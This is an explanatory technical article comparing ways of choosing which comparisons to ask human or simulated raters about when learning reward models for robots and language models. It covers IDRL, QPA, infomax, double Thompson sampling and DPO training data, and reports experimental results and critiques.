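The largest test used eight standard movement tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 comparisons of short clips. On average, IDRL reached good policies faster than random queries or information gain on the reward, but results varied by task. It won clearly on the one-legged Hopper, roughly tied on the two-legged Walker, and lost to random queries on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the HalfCheetah loss, since that was the only task the experimenters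 used to tune their settings.

Part of the average gain may also have come from which clips were available to IDRL, rather than how it chose among them. IDRL could ask about behaviour from its three candidate policies as well as the current policy, while the other rules could ask only about the current policy. When Lindner and colleagues removed the candidate policies' clips, IDRL usually did worse, although it did better in one task. With five runs per task, these differences are hard to attribute to the query rule alone.

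### Forty hours to save a few questions

IDRL needs fewer answers but more computation. It trains several policies every time it updates the candidates, and a full run in the corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other rules. Updating only once reduced the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but led to the higher regret shown in the table. The MuJoCo tasks took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20. Lindner and colleagues recommend the method when answers are scarcer than computing time. They also assume that the robot can practise easily, which is true in a simulator but often not for a physical machine.

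A later method gets similar guidance with much less computation, although its tasks differ from those of 2021. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It trains several reward functions and, for each one, a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. It then asks about the two clips for which two value functions' estimates of the gap in value between the clips differ most. Because the functions share most of one network, a run takes around an hour on one graphics processor.

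Yang and colleagues explain why they use values with an example similar to the muddled explanations C and D. Two actions end the task immediately and have uncertain rewards between −1 and 1. Two others earn nothing now but lead to high rewards later. A rule that selects queries by reward uncertainty compares the first two actions, though no good policy would choose either.

Their experiments also retest IDRL, with only ten queries per task. The table shows average normalised scores on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm (Meta-World) and six mazes for a four-legged robot (Antmaze). The disagreement rule selects the queries on which the members of a reward ensemble disagree most, so it is a form of infomax.

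| Method | Meta-World | Antmaze |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

The ten Meta-World scores listed for OPRIDE actually average 67.3. IDRL targets differences in return between good policies, so Yang and colleagues misread it when they group it with earlier rules that learn about the reward function, in contrast to their own focus on the optimal policy. OPRIDE and IDRL are both forms of reward-relevant querying, and their large lead over the disagreement rule is better evidence for the general idea than the small difference between them.

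OPRIDE's lead over IDRL is also partly due to a separate feature, which gives less weight to the future wherever the value estimates disagree. A cleaner test keeps that feature fixed and varies only the queries. On seven robot-arm tasks, the average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with the disagreement rule and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Two of the tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, accounted for about 70% of the gain over the disagreement rule. On the other five, the disagreement rule averaged 74 and OPRIDE's rule averaged 85, a much smaller gain.

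### When the walls move

A reward model trained this way may be useless in a different environment. Suppose someone removes a wall in the food grid and opens a route to the pear. The robot has no rating for the pear or for the cherry, which it may now have to give up to reach the pear, so its two answers are no longer enough to choose a route. A robot that had asked about all four items could simply plan a new one.

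Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises. This matters because they justify learning a reward function, instead of a policy directly, partly by arguing that policies transfer poorly between environments. A reward model that covers only the differences between the current best policies loses some of that advantage. To address this, they suggest looking for good policies across a range of environments. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) goes further than IDRL by selecting rewards to label according to their effect on the policy, without learning a reward model.

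Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build on IDRL's observation by choosing queries according to where the system will be used. The designer first chooses a measure of agreement between two reward functions, such as whether they predict the same answers to questions from that setting. The rule then selects the query that should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement on that measure. It no longer selects queries to resolve differences that have no effect in the new setting.

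In one test, a simulated arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon by asking about the movements of one robot model, and the experimenters evaluated the learned reward on another model. In a second, the system learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied what it learned to a philosophy forum. In both tests, the new rule beat choosing queries by information gain about the reward. But Ellis and colleagues simulated the raters and measured how well reward functions agreed, not how well a policy trained on them performed. Their approach also requires the designer to know in advance where the system will be deployed, so it would help with the missing wall only if someone had foreseen its removal.

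*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) varies the environment instead. Like IDRL, its method draws plausible reward functions and trains a policy for each. It then generates hypothetical changes to the map, such as gravel in place of grass, and searches for a map on which comparing two of these policies would be especially informative. The learned rewards carried over to maps the system had not trained on. However, the method gains this breadth by going back to maximising information about all the reward weights, which gives up the efficiency that made two answers enough for the food robot.

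Narrow questions can also leave out information a robot needs. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot learn from demonstrations first, then ask about whatever the demonstrations had left unclear, such as how far to keep a coffee cup from a person. In simulation, this beat standard queries by 13% after five answers, and it also helped in a study with 12 participants. The robot could also tell raters to consider only the unclear feature. This improved results with the participants, who answered ten queries per task. In longer simulated runs with one unclear feature, however, performance peaked early and then declined. The answers showed how much distance from the person mattered, but not how to balance it against what the robot had already learned.

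## Queries about behaviour the robot has already abandoned

Choosing queries by uncertainty had disappointed researchers before the corridor experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari agents. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent the rater those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They called the rule a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

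Later results were mixed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random and slowed the training of the reward model, so it used random selection. *PEBBLE* (2021), whose training method many later robotics studies built on, found a gain from disagreement on a four-legged robot but none on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) also found a gain on the four-legged robot, even though the simulated rater called more of the selected pairs a tie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that uncertainty rules often seem to beat random selection. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs over random ones, and concluded that the amount of behaviour in each query matters more than which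 clips the rater sees.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that such carefully chosen queries often help so little because of where the candidate clips come from.

### A pool full of old clips

PEBBLE trains its policy *off-policy*, which means the policy keeps learning from experience that its earlier versions collected, so it needs much less practice. PEBBLE stores this experience in a replay buffer and recalculates the rewards there whenever the reward model changes. It also uses a copy of the buffer as the candidate pool for queries.

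Suppose a robot has stopped flailing on the floor and begun to walk. The pool still contains clips of the flailing, and if raters have judged few of them, the reward models will tend to disagree about them. A rule that selects queries by disagreement therefore picks these clips, and the rater's answer improves the reward model's scores for movements the robot no longer makes. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*.

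Random selection from the same pool has the same problem. If 10 of 100 stored trajectories come from roughly the current policy, a random pair of clips has a 1% chance of including two clips from those trajectories and an 81% chance of including none. This could explain why the two rules often perform similarly.

Hu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a two-dimensional map. A point starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10), moving up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route is a diagonal of nine steps. The true reward is the negative of the distance to the goal. A simulated rater compares five-step clips and answers only eight queries. Three versions of the experiment all start with a random query. After that, one keeps choosing at random, another chooses by disagreement, and the third chooses from the clips the policy has collected most recently.

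In a plot of several early queries, the random and disagreement queries mostly fell outside the places that the current policy was visiting. The third version asked about places the policy did visit, and it learned much faster. Its reward model penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did. As with IDRL, the reward model did not have to be accurate everywhere to be useful.

The same pattern appeared in three locomotion tasks, measured by how likely the current policy was to behave as in each queried clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's clips. Restricting the pool to recent clips raised it and also produced better policies.

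A short piece of mathematics supports the idea. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the situations and actions that the current policy produces, and α the average error in fitting a value function to that reward model. Then:

error in the policy's estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the error in value. The derivation assumes that the mix of situations stays the same from one step to the next. Errors in situations the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the bound only covers how well the system evaluates its current policy. To find a better policy, the system also needs to know something about actions the current one rarely takes.

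### Asking about the last ten attempts

The remedy, which Hu and colleagues call QPA, for query-policy alignment, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. The candidate pool keeps only the most recent trajectories, usually ten, and the system draws pairs from it at random. This is *policy-aligned query selection*.
2. Half of the experience used to train the policy comes from those recent trajectories and half from the whole store.
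3. The system cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them all the same label.

The changes take about 20 lines of code, and QPA needs one reward model instead of an ensemble of three. The settings for the comparison methods cap their pool at 100 trajectories. At the usual 1,000 steps per locomotion episode, that is 100,000 steps of practice, compared with 10,000 for QPA. On the Walker tasks, the system asked for feedback every 20,000 steps, so the larger pool spanned five rounds of feedback.

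The main experiments cover six locomotion tasks and three tasks for a robot arm. A scripted judge always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so there is no rater noise. The baselines are PEBBLE and SURF, a variant of PEBBLE that also trains on guessed labels for pairs nobody has judged. Both pick queries by disagreement. The last column shows a policy trained directly on the true reward. Figures are average returns for locomotion and average success rates for the arm, over five runs.

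| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
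| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task. On the locomotion tasks, its return is 21% to 107% higher than PEBBLE's. It also needs fewer answers, most clearly on Walker's walking task, where QPA reached a return of 672 with 60 answers and PEBBLE reached 571 with 150. QPA also beat PEBBLE in a test on Cheetah with 100 real human answers, which the experimenters supplied themselves.

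Some of the other leads are less certain. On the Quadruped walking task, QPA leads PEBBLE by 179 points, but each method's standard deviation is about 300. With the robot arm, the lead is only five to seven percentage points, and most standard deviations are around 40.

An outside test also found no overall advantage with the arm. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six arm tasks, and after a million steps each averaged a 53% success rate. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% to 42%) but worse at closing a window (26% to 60%) and unlocking a door (28% to 52%), although it had been slightly ahead on the door task in the original experiments. Ni and colleagues were testing a competing method of their own, but they used the original settings for QPA.

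### How much of the gain comes from the queries

QPA changes three things at once, so the table cannot show what the queries alone contribute. To find out, Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one by one. Restricting the pool helped by itself, but QPA reached its full performance only with the second change as well. The shorter clips helped on most tasks.

The size of the pool mattered too. On the Quadruped running task, a pool of 50 trajectories brought no improvement. A pool of five was not reliably better than a pool of ten, perhaps because clips from so few attempts look alike, so comparing them reveals little.

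These results are good evidence for using fresh clips, at least in locomotion, but they do less to explain why choosing clips by disagreement sometimes fails to help. Hu and colleagues point out that *on-policy* methods, which train only on the current policy's latest behaviour, do not suffer from misalignment, although they need far more practice. Christiano and colleagues trained their robots on-policy and took clips from the resulting trajectories, and Ibarz and colleagues took clips from each round's new trajectories. Stale clips therefore cannot explain why disagreement failed to help in those two studies. Disagreement did help on the four-legged robot in *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref*, where the pool contained old behaviour. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but something besides staleness must be limiting how well disagreement works.

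Ni and colleagues suggest that a clip in which the robot barely moves can have a very uncertain score, but is hard to judge and has little to do with the task. Their rule prefers pairs of clips with a lot of movement in different directions.

The older work contains separate evidence for keeping queries current. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human feedback at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. Queries also stay current when a language model writes new candidates for each round.

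### Better behaviour somewhere else

A robot that asks only about its recent attempts may never learn that a very different approach is better. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, call QPA "overly exploitative" and argue that it leaves blind spots in the reward model, which can keep the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour. The missed approach is like response D, the excellent explanation that the reward model had wrongly rated as poor.

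Hu and colleagues tested wider questioning by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store and the rest from the recent pool. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that random queries from the store include high-reward behaviour only by chance, while each one uses up an answer that could have improved the current policy.

The QPA paper also distinguishes exploring with queries from exploring with actions. QPA's training algorithm rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so new behaviour can enter the recent pool without any queries about old clips. Removing that reward hurt performance.

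This answers only part of the objection. Varied actions will turn up a slightly longer stride, but they are unlikely to lead the robot to a better gait if it must first try many behaviours with low predicted reward. The test with the whole store doesn't settle the matter either, because the store consists largely of behaviour from when the robot was worse. Queries about past attempts can identify good behaviour that the robot abandoned, but not behaviour it has never tried.

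Driss and colleagues instead train several policies at once on a shared reward model. One maximises the predicted reward. The others also receive a bonus for behaving in recognisably different ways, but only while their predicted reward stays above a set fraction of the first policy's. Raters then compare clips from different policies. In simulations, this method got out of routines in which single-policy methods stayed stuck, and it coped better with raters who make mistakes on similar clips. The scripted judge in the QPA experiments never makes such mistakes, which probably makes a method that compares recent attempts with one another look better than it would with raters who do.

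They also tried an alternative, giving each policy its own member of a standard reward ensemble. The members were so similar that the policies behaved much like QPA's single policy. The same problem could affect any method that relies on drawing several plausible reward functions, including double Thompson sampling.

Other researchers have tried to combine relevance with breadth. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DUO, which favours clips that are informative, varied and close to the current policy. *UBP2* (2026) goes back to searching the whole store, but it ranks pairs by high predicted preference as well as uncertainty, so it can pick old clips that look promising and skip most of the ones that show flailing.

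### When every question takes two minutes

Uncertainty can also lead to unhelpful queries when the pool contains no old behaviour. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which a person has to wear to judge. In each query, the user tries a new control setting for an assumed two minutes and compares it with the previous one. The system has to learn how settings affect the user, such as how tiring they make walking, and which of these outcomes the user prefers.

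They compared three ways of choosing the next setting on 30 simulated users, with eight control parameters and eight outcomes. One chose at random. Another used mutual information, the entropy calculation that separated the poems from the tax answers, and picked the setting whose predicted outcome would give the most informative comparison. The third, *boundary lookahead*, works in three steps:

1. Find 32 settings for which the user's preference over the previous setting is especially uncertain and the outcome is still worth learning about.
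2. For each possible trial, predict what the system would learn about outcomes and preferences.
3. Choose the trial that should most reduce the average uncertainty across all 32.

To predict preferences with 10% error, random queries needed 958 answers, mutual information 563 and boundary lookahead 413. Boundary lookahead therefore needed 545 fewer answers than random queries, which saves a user about 18 hours. It needed most of its 413 answers to predict choices between closely matched options. When the test left out the closest pairs, it reached the same accuracy after about 50 answers.

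Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more answers than random queries. Park and Collins suggest that in a large space the rule can favour queries in "weakly constrained regions", where plausible reward functions disagree because each extrapolates differently from distant data. The robot in Hu and colleagues' example had left such a region, whereas the user in Park and Collins' study may never have been in one. In both cases, a large disagreement may reflect the lack of data more than the value of an answer.

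Boundary lookahead tries to predict preferences accurately for good and bad settings alike, so it is not a form of reward-relevant querying. When the system could choose freely, boundary lookahead and mutual information led to about equally good final settings after 1,000 queries. Boundary lookahead did better only when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight control parameters, in 210 different ways, to imitate new hardware or safety limits. They have not yet tried the method on people.

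## Choosing two of a hundred answers: the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment

For language models, the case against infomax began with a Google DeepMind experiment that Dwaracherla and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2024. They warned that infomax can use queries on responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor, and their results seemed to support this. They believed their results were the first evidence that actively selecting queries substantially helps in tuning a large language model. Experiments from 2026 have since revised these conclusions, partly because they trained the language model itself, which the 2024 experiment left unchanged.

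A language model might write one ingenious idea among millions of ordinary ones. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, but finding the ingenious one takes a lot of feedback. Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the experiment because they thought better queries might bring "superhuman ingenuity" decades sooner.

### A hundred candidates and one bit

Each round used 32 prompts drawn at random from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a query rule picked two for the simulated rater. A hundred candidates make 4,950 possible pairs, so the choice of rule matters much more than it does with four candidates.

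The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with the human choice about 75% of the time. Each vote was a random draw from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

The reward model being trained was far smaller, a network with two layers of 128 units that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of the prompt and response as input. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used an ensemble of ten such networks. Training used only the latest 3,200 answers, which made up 8% of the feedback after 40,000 queries (1,250 rounds).

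To measure progress, the experimenters used best-of-100 on 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the simulated rater compared the reward model's pick with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The *win rate* is the average probability that the rater prefers the pick. The experimenters averaged the results over five random seeds. Gemini Nano never changed, so any improvement came from choosing better among responses it could already write.

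### Two rules that ignore uncertainty

Infomax and double Thompson sampling competed with two simpler rules. *Passive exploration* is the standard practice of comparing whichever two responses the language model writes. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores:

chance of picking response i ∝ exp(r(i) / τ)

It picks two different responses this way. The temperature τ controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. In the blue-sky example, random selection would compare the two clear explanations, A and B, 17% of the time. Boltzmann exploration does so 25% of the time at τ = 10, 94% at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.1.

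Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures from almost zero, which effectively compares the two highest-scoring responses, to 1,000, which effectively compares two random ones. Low temperatures worked best, and a variant that always included the top-scoring response was no better. The tuned version is therefore probably close to the best that a rule can do with scores alone.

Adding a fifth response, E, shows the weakness of using scores alone. Suppose E's estimated reward is 1.0, well below those of A and B, but with a standard deviation of 2.0 because the reward model was trained on few responses like it. E has about a 27% chance of being the best of the five, so double Thompson sampling draws it often. Boltzmann exploration at τ = 0.1 would include E in only about one query in 7,000. Raising τ to 1 would include E regularly, but it would include a thoroughly tested response with a score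 of 1.0 just as often.

The experiment's version of double Thompson sampling represented uncertainty only coarsely. Each of the ten networks scores one of the hundred responses highest, so sampling from the networks could select at most ten different responses. If all ten networks scored the same response highest, the algorithm chose the second response at random. Ensembles of more than ten networks brought little further improvement.

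### An early lead that did not last

Active exploration beat passive exploration, and double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. At a dollar a label, that would save about $27,000. But it requires more computation, because 3,000 queries with 100 candidates each require 300,000 generated responses, while 30,000 passive queries with two each require 60,000.

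Dwaracherla and colleagues thought the advantage might grow to several orders of magnitude with billions of queries, although they called their plots inconclusive. This projection calls for caution because every rule's win rate appeared to level off. A rule near its ceiling needs more and more queries for each small improvement, while a better rule may have passed the same win rate long before. The ratio of their query counts can therefore become enormous even if their final win rates differ only modestly.

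### Why the order could change

Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote that infomax's decline "may be due to" its pursuit of information, useful or not. They did not report which responses infomax had selected, though they could have checked this explanation by looking up the simulated rater's scores for those responses. Melikidze and colleagues later examined the responses that different rules chose in their own experiment.

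Gemini Nano wrote new candidates whenever a prompt came up, so infomax could not waste feedback on the same muddled explanation repeatedly. Any waste would have to come from repeated queries about the same kind of poor response. For example, infomax might keep choosing pairs of rambling answers to find out which is worse, even though the reward model already scores rambling answers low.

An invented example shows how infomax could help early and fall behind later. Suppose the true rewards of the 100 candidates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With random pairs, this spread would make the simulated rater repeat its label about 63% of the time, close to the 62% in the experiment. Suppose also that the reward model can identify a group of good responses but can only pick at random within it.

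| What the reward model can identify | Average reward of its pick | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| The better half | 0.8 | 65% |
| The top ten | 1.7 | 81% |
| The best response | 2.5 | 89% |

Most of the improvement comes from coarse distinctions, such as whether a response answers the question at all. The ten networks disagree about these distinctions at the start, so they can learn them quickly from feedback on the pairs they disagree about most. Picking the single best response, rather than just one of the top ten, requires finer comparisons between good responses. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two top-ten responses, and infomax will rarely choose one of them if the networks disagree more about other pairs.

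This would explain why infomax slows down, but not why its win rate levelled off so far below that of double Thompson sampling. Infomax should start choosing the good responses once little uncertainty remains about the poor ones, as it did after seven queries in the blue-sky example.

Perhaps that uncertainty never went away. Infomax picks the pair of responses with the largest of 4,950 estimates of disagreement, which favours strange responses on which ten small networks extrapolate differently. Park and Collins suspected the same problem in their exoskeleton simulations. The limit of 3,200 stored answers could have made the problem worse. If infomax spent a hundred rounds mostly on strange or poor responses, the reward model would have had little else to train on and could have lost some of what it had learned about good ones.

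Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the levelling-off in all the curves to the reward model's limited capacity. But in a separate test, widening a single network from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial improvement. The limit may therefore lie in Gemini Nano's internal representation, which the reward model could not adjust.

Tuning might also account for part of the gap. The experimenters tuned each rule separately and found that infomax benefited from more training steps after each round, while the other rules eventually overfitted. They tried 1, 10 and 100 steps, so infomax might have done better with more than 100. They could tune this way because they worked in simulation, whereas a developer who pays for every label cannot easily rerun the whole process to find the best settings.

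### How a wrong prediction recovered

To show what uncertainty estimates add, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed two responses to a single test prompt. Double Thompson sampling eventually chose the first, and Boltzmann exploration chose the second. The simulated rater prefers the first 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.30. Distinguishing that preference from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 170 votes on this pair.

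At some points in training, the ensemble's average prediction wrongly put the first response's chance of winning below 50%. But the upper end of its range, two standard deviations above the average, stayed above 50%, so the ensemble had not ruled out that the first response was better. By 40,000 queries, the average had risen back above 50%, while the single reward model used by Boltzmann exploration still favoured the second response.

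Neither rule could have selected these two responses for comparison, because the prompt came from the test set. The correction must have come from feedback on similar responses to other prompts. If some of the ten networks rank one kind of response first and others rank another kind first, double Thompson sampling will tend to show the rater both. If a single reward model underrates one kind, the low-temperature comparisons that could correct the mistake will tend to leave that kind out.

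A broader test supports this account of the ensemble. After training on 40,000 queries, the ensemble and the single network predicted individual answers about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several answers together. In this test, the same two queries came up repeatedly, which helps to separate ignorance from rater noise. The two tax answers from the first ensemble example, where the three members' predictions averaged 0.50, show why. The ensemble's predicted chance that the first answer wins two votes in a row is:

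(0.88² + 0.50² + 0.12²) / 3 = 0.35

A single model that predicts 0.50 gives 0.25. The ensemble's figure is higher because a first vote for an answer makes a second more likely, which is when a rater's vote is worth collecting.

The single-prompt case compares double Thompson sampling only with Boltzmann exploration. Infomax used the same kind of ensemble as double Thompson sampling, so the ability to represent uncertainty cannot explain why infomax fell behind. The gap must come from how the two rules used the ensemble, the answers they collected, or the tuning.

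### A test that suited double Thompson sampling

Double Thompson sampling collects the kind of knowledge that the best-of-100 test measures. It picks responses that a plausible reward function ranks first among 100 from Gemini Nano, and the test scores the response that the finished reward model ranks first among 100 from the same model. Errors about the other 99 don't affect the score unless they move one of those responses into first place.

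That is a fair test for a company that plans to use best-of-100, but Dwaracherla and colleagues chose it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses scores for every response the policy generates, including mediocre ones, and as the policy changes, it starts to generate responses that the original model would rarely have produced. A reward model trained only on Gemini Nano's best responses may score both kinds inaccurately.

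The simulated rater also made the task easier, because it chose between responses using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumed, which real raters follow only loosely. The same rater provided the training feedback and judged the final responses, so the win rate measures how well each system learned to produce responses that this rater prefers. About a quarter of the rater's own preferences differ from the choices people made.

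Later in 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested similar rules in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, while also training the language model. They argued that double Thompson sampling did not fit the DeepMind experiment, because the rule is meant to minimise regret while learning and the experiment judged only how well the system performed afterwards. On a summarisation task, they compared double Thompson sampling with a form of infomax and with a hybrid, which picks its first response by Thompson sampling and then adds the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain.

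During training, double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses and infomax showed the worst. But when Liu and colleagues tested the policies on their own, the hybrid had learned most efficiently, followed by infomax and then double Thompson sampling. The simulated rater made no random errors in this test, which should have favoured double Thompson sampling, because such errors do the most damage when two responses are close in quality. Liu and colleagues suggest that two similarly good responses also give direct training methods such as DPO a weaker signal.

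Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the DeepMind design, with a frozen language model and best-of-N. It stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the frozen model could not produce better answers. *AERO* uses the same hybrid rule to choose which prompts to send to a rater. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returns to infomax, for a language model that learns after every batch of answers. Dwaracherla and two others from the 2024 experiment also worked on it.

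## When two strong answers teach a policy little: the ActiveUltraFeedback comparison

The 2024 experiment favoured double Thompson sampling, but all its candidates came from one small model that never changed. In 2026, Melikidze and colleagues compared the same rules using candidates from 30 language models, and trained both a reward model and a policy on the resulting labels. Infomax spent its queries on poor responses, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had suspected. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, but the policy it produced was hardly any better than infomax's.

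### Thirty models and two tests

The 30 models come from 12 families and range in size from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model answers every prompt, so a rule can choose from 435 pairs of answers for each prompt. The main experiment uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and each rule selects one pair per prompt.

An ensemble of 20 small networks guides the selection. The networks share a frozen language model already trained as a reward model, so the ensemble starts with substantial information about what people like.

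The judge, a large language model called Qwen 3 235B, scores each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average is preferred. This judge doesn't make the random errors of a Bradley-Terry rater, but its preferences differ from people's. In one check, it agreed with human choices about 63% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues train two new models on each rule's labels, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open language model. One is a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, which covers areas such as factuality, maths and safety. The other is a DPO policy, tested on maths problems, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its responses with another model's. Scores run from 0 to 1. The starting model scores 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averages 0.506 on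 the four policy tests, and the table shows the gains over those figures. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 or 0.008 on the policy average.

| Query rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
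| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

MaxMinLCB is similar to double Thompson sampling but more cautious. It picks the response with the best guaranteed chance of beating its toughest opponent, then pairs it with that opponent.

### Why infomax prefers erratic models

Infomax mostly selected responses from smaller and older models. The responses the judge preferred in Infomax's pairs averaged 3.67, barely above the 3.56 average for those it rejected in random pairs.

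Melikidze and colleagues attribute the pattern to consistency. Recent large models almost always score close to 5, so the ensemble's uncertainty about their answers is low. A small model sometimes writes an excellent answer but often fails, which makes the uncertainty higher. If every failure were obvious from the text, all 20 networks would give the failed answers low scores, and erratic quality alone wouldn't raise the uncertainty. The difficult cases are probably answers such as a tidy, confident maths solution with one wrong step. Some networks may score it highly for its tidiness while others give it a lower score because of signs of the error.

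Suppose strong responses have an estimated reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and erratic ones have an estimated reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Infomax worked best in this comparison with bounds two standard deviations either side of each estimate. With those bounds, the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic preference probabilities is 0.96 for two erratic responses, 0.54 for two strong ones and 0.20 for one of each. Infomax therefore chooses two erratic responses and ranks the mixed pair last.

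Infomax's queries were useful for training the reward model, which gained 0.297, against 0.278 with random pairs. The difference of 0.019 falls just short of the threshold. On three other collections of prompts, infomax's reward model beat the random one twice and lost once. The waste was in the policy, which gained about a third as much as with random pairs and also did worse on all three other collections.

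### What DPO learns from two excellent responses

Double Thompson sampling selected strong responses, and even the ones the judge rejected averaged 4.58. Yet the policy trained on its pairs gained only half as much as the one trained on random pairs. Its lead over infomax was 0.007, below the threshold, and the two rules were within 0.003 of each other on the other three collections. Double Thompson sampling also produced a worse reward model than either infomax or random pairs.

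DPO doesn't see the judge's scores. At the start of training, it gives every pair the same weight, whether the scores are 4.9 and 4.8 or 4.9 and 1.6. The gap matters because it affects what distinguishes the two responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO aims for when the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws:

new probability ∝ starting probability × (frequency among preferred / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

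Melikidze and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Before rescaling, a kind of response that is 10% more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones becomes about 2.6 times as likely, while a kind that is equally common in both groups does not become more likely. Under double Thompson sampling, excellent responses are common in both groups, so the ratio of their frequencies is close to 1. The policy then mainly learns whatever else separates the two groups, such as a preference for lists or a particular model's phrasing.

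So finding the best response and building a useful training pair are different tasks. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) makes the same distinction for scoring rules in general, noting that a score that selects good responses can still produce poor training data because DPO trains only on the pairs.

### Learning from the difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In their simplest test, which counted bold section headings, a small Llama model started with an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81, because the model learned to favor more headings and went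 far beyond the number in the examples.

The effect also appeared in ordinary training. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 starting model to prefer responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters over those from one with 1.5 billion. The larger Qwen model averages 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as the starting model's 57.2, but the trained policy reached 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models, produced a score of 63.0.

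They prove a version of this for a simple classifier. If the ideal classifier is a direction, two weak teachers might point partly along it, with alignments of 0.3 and 0.2. Moving towards the first and away from the second gives a net push of 0.1 in the right direction, even if the student's own alignment is already 0.8. The teachers' mistakes also leave a push, but with many parameters they rarely point the same way as the student's own mistakes, so training helps as long as it stops before they build up.

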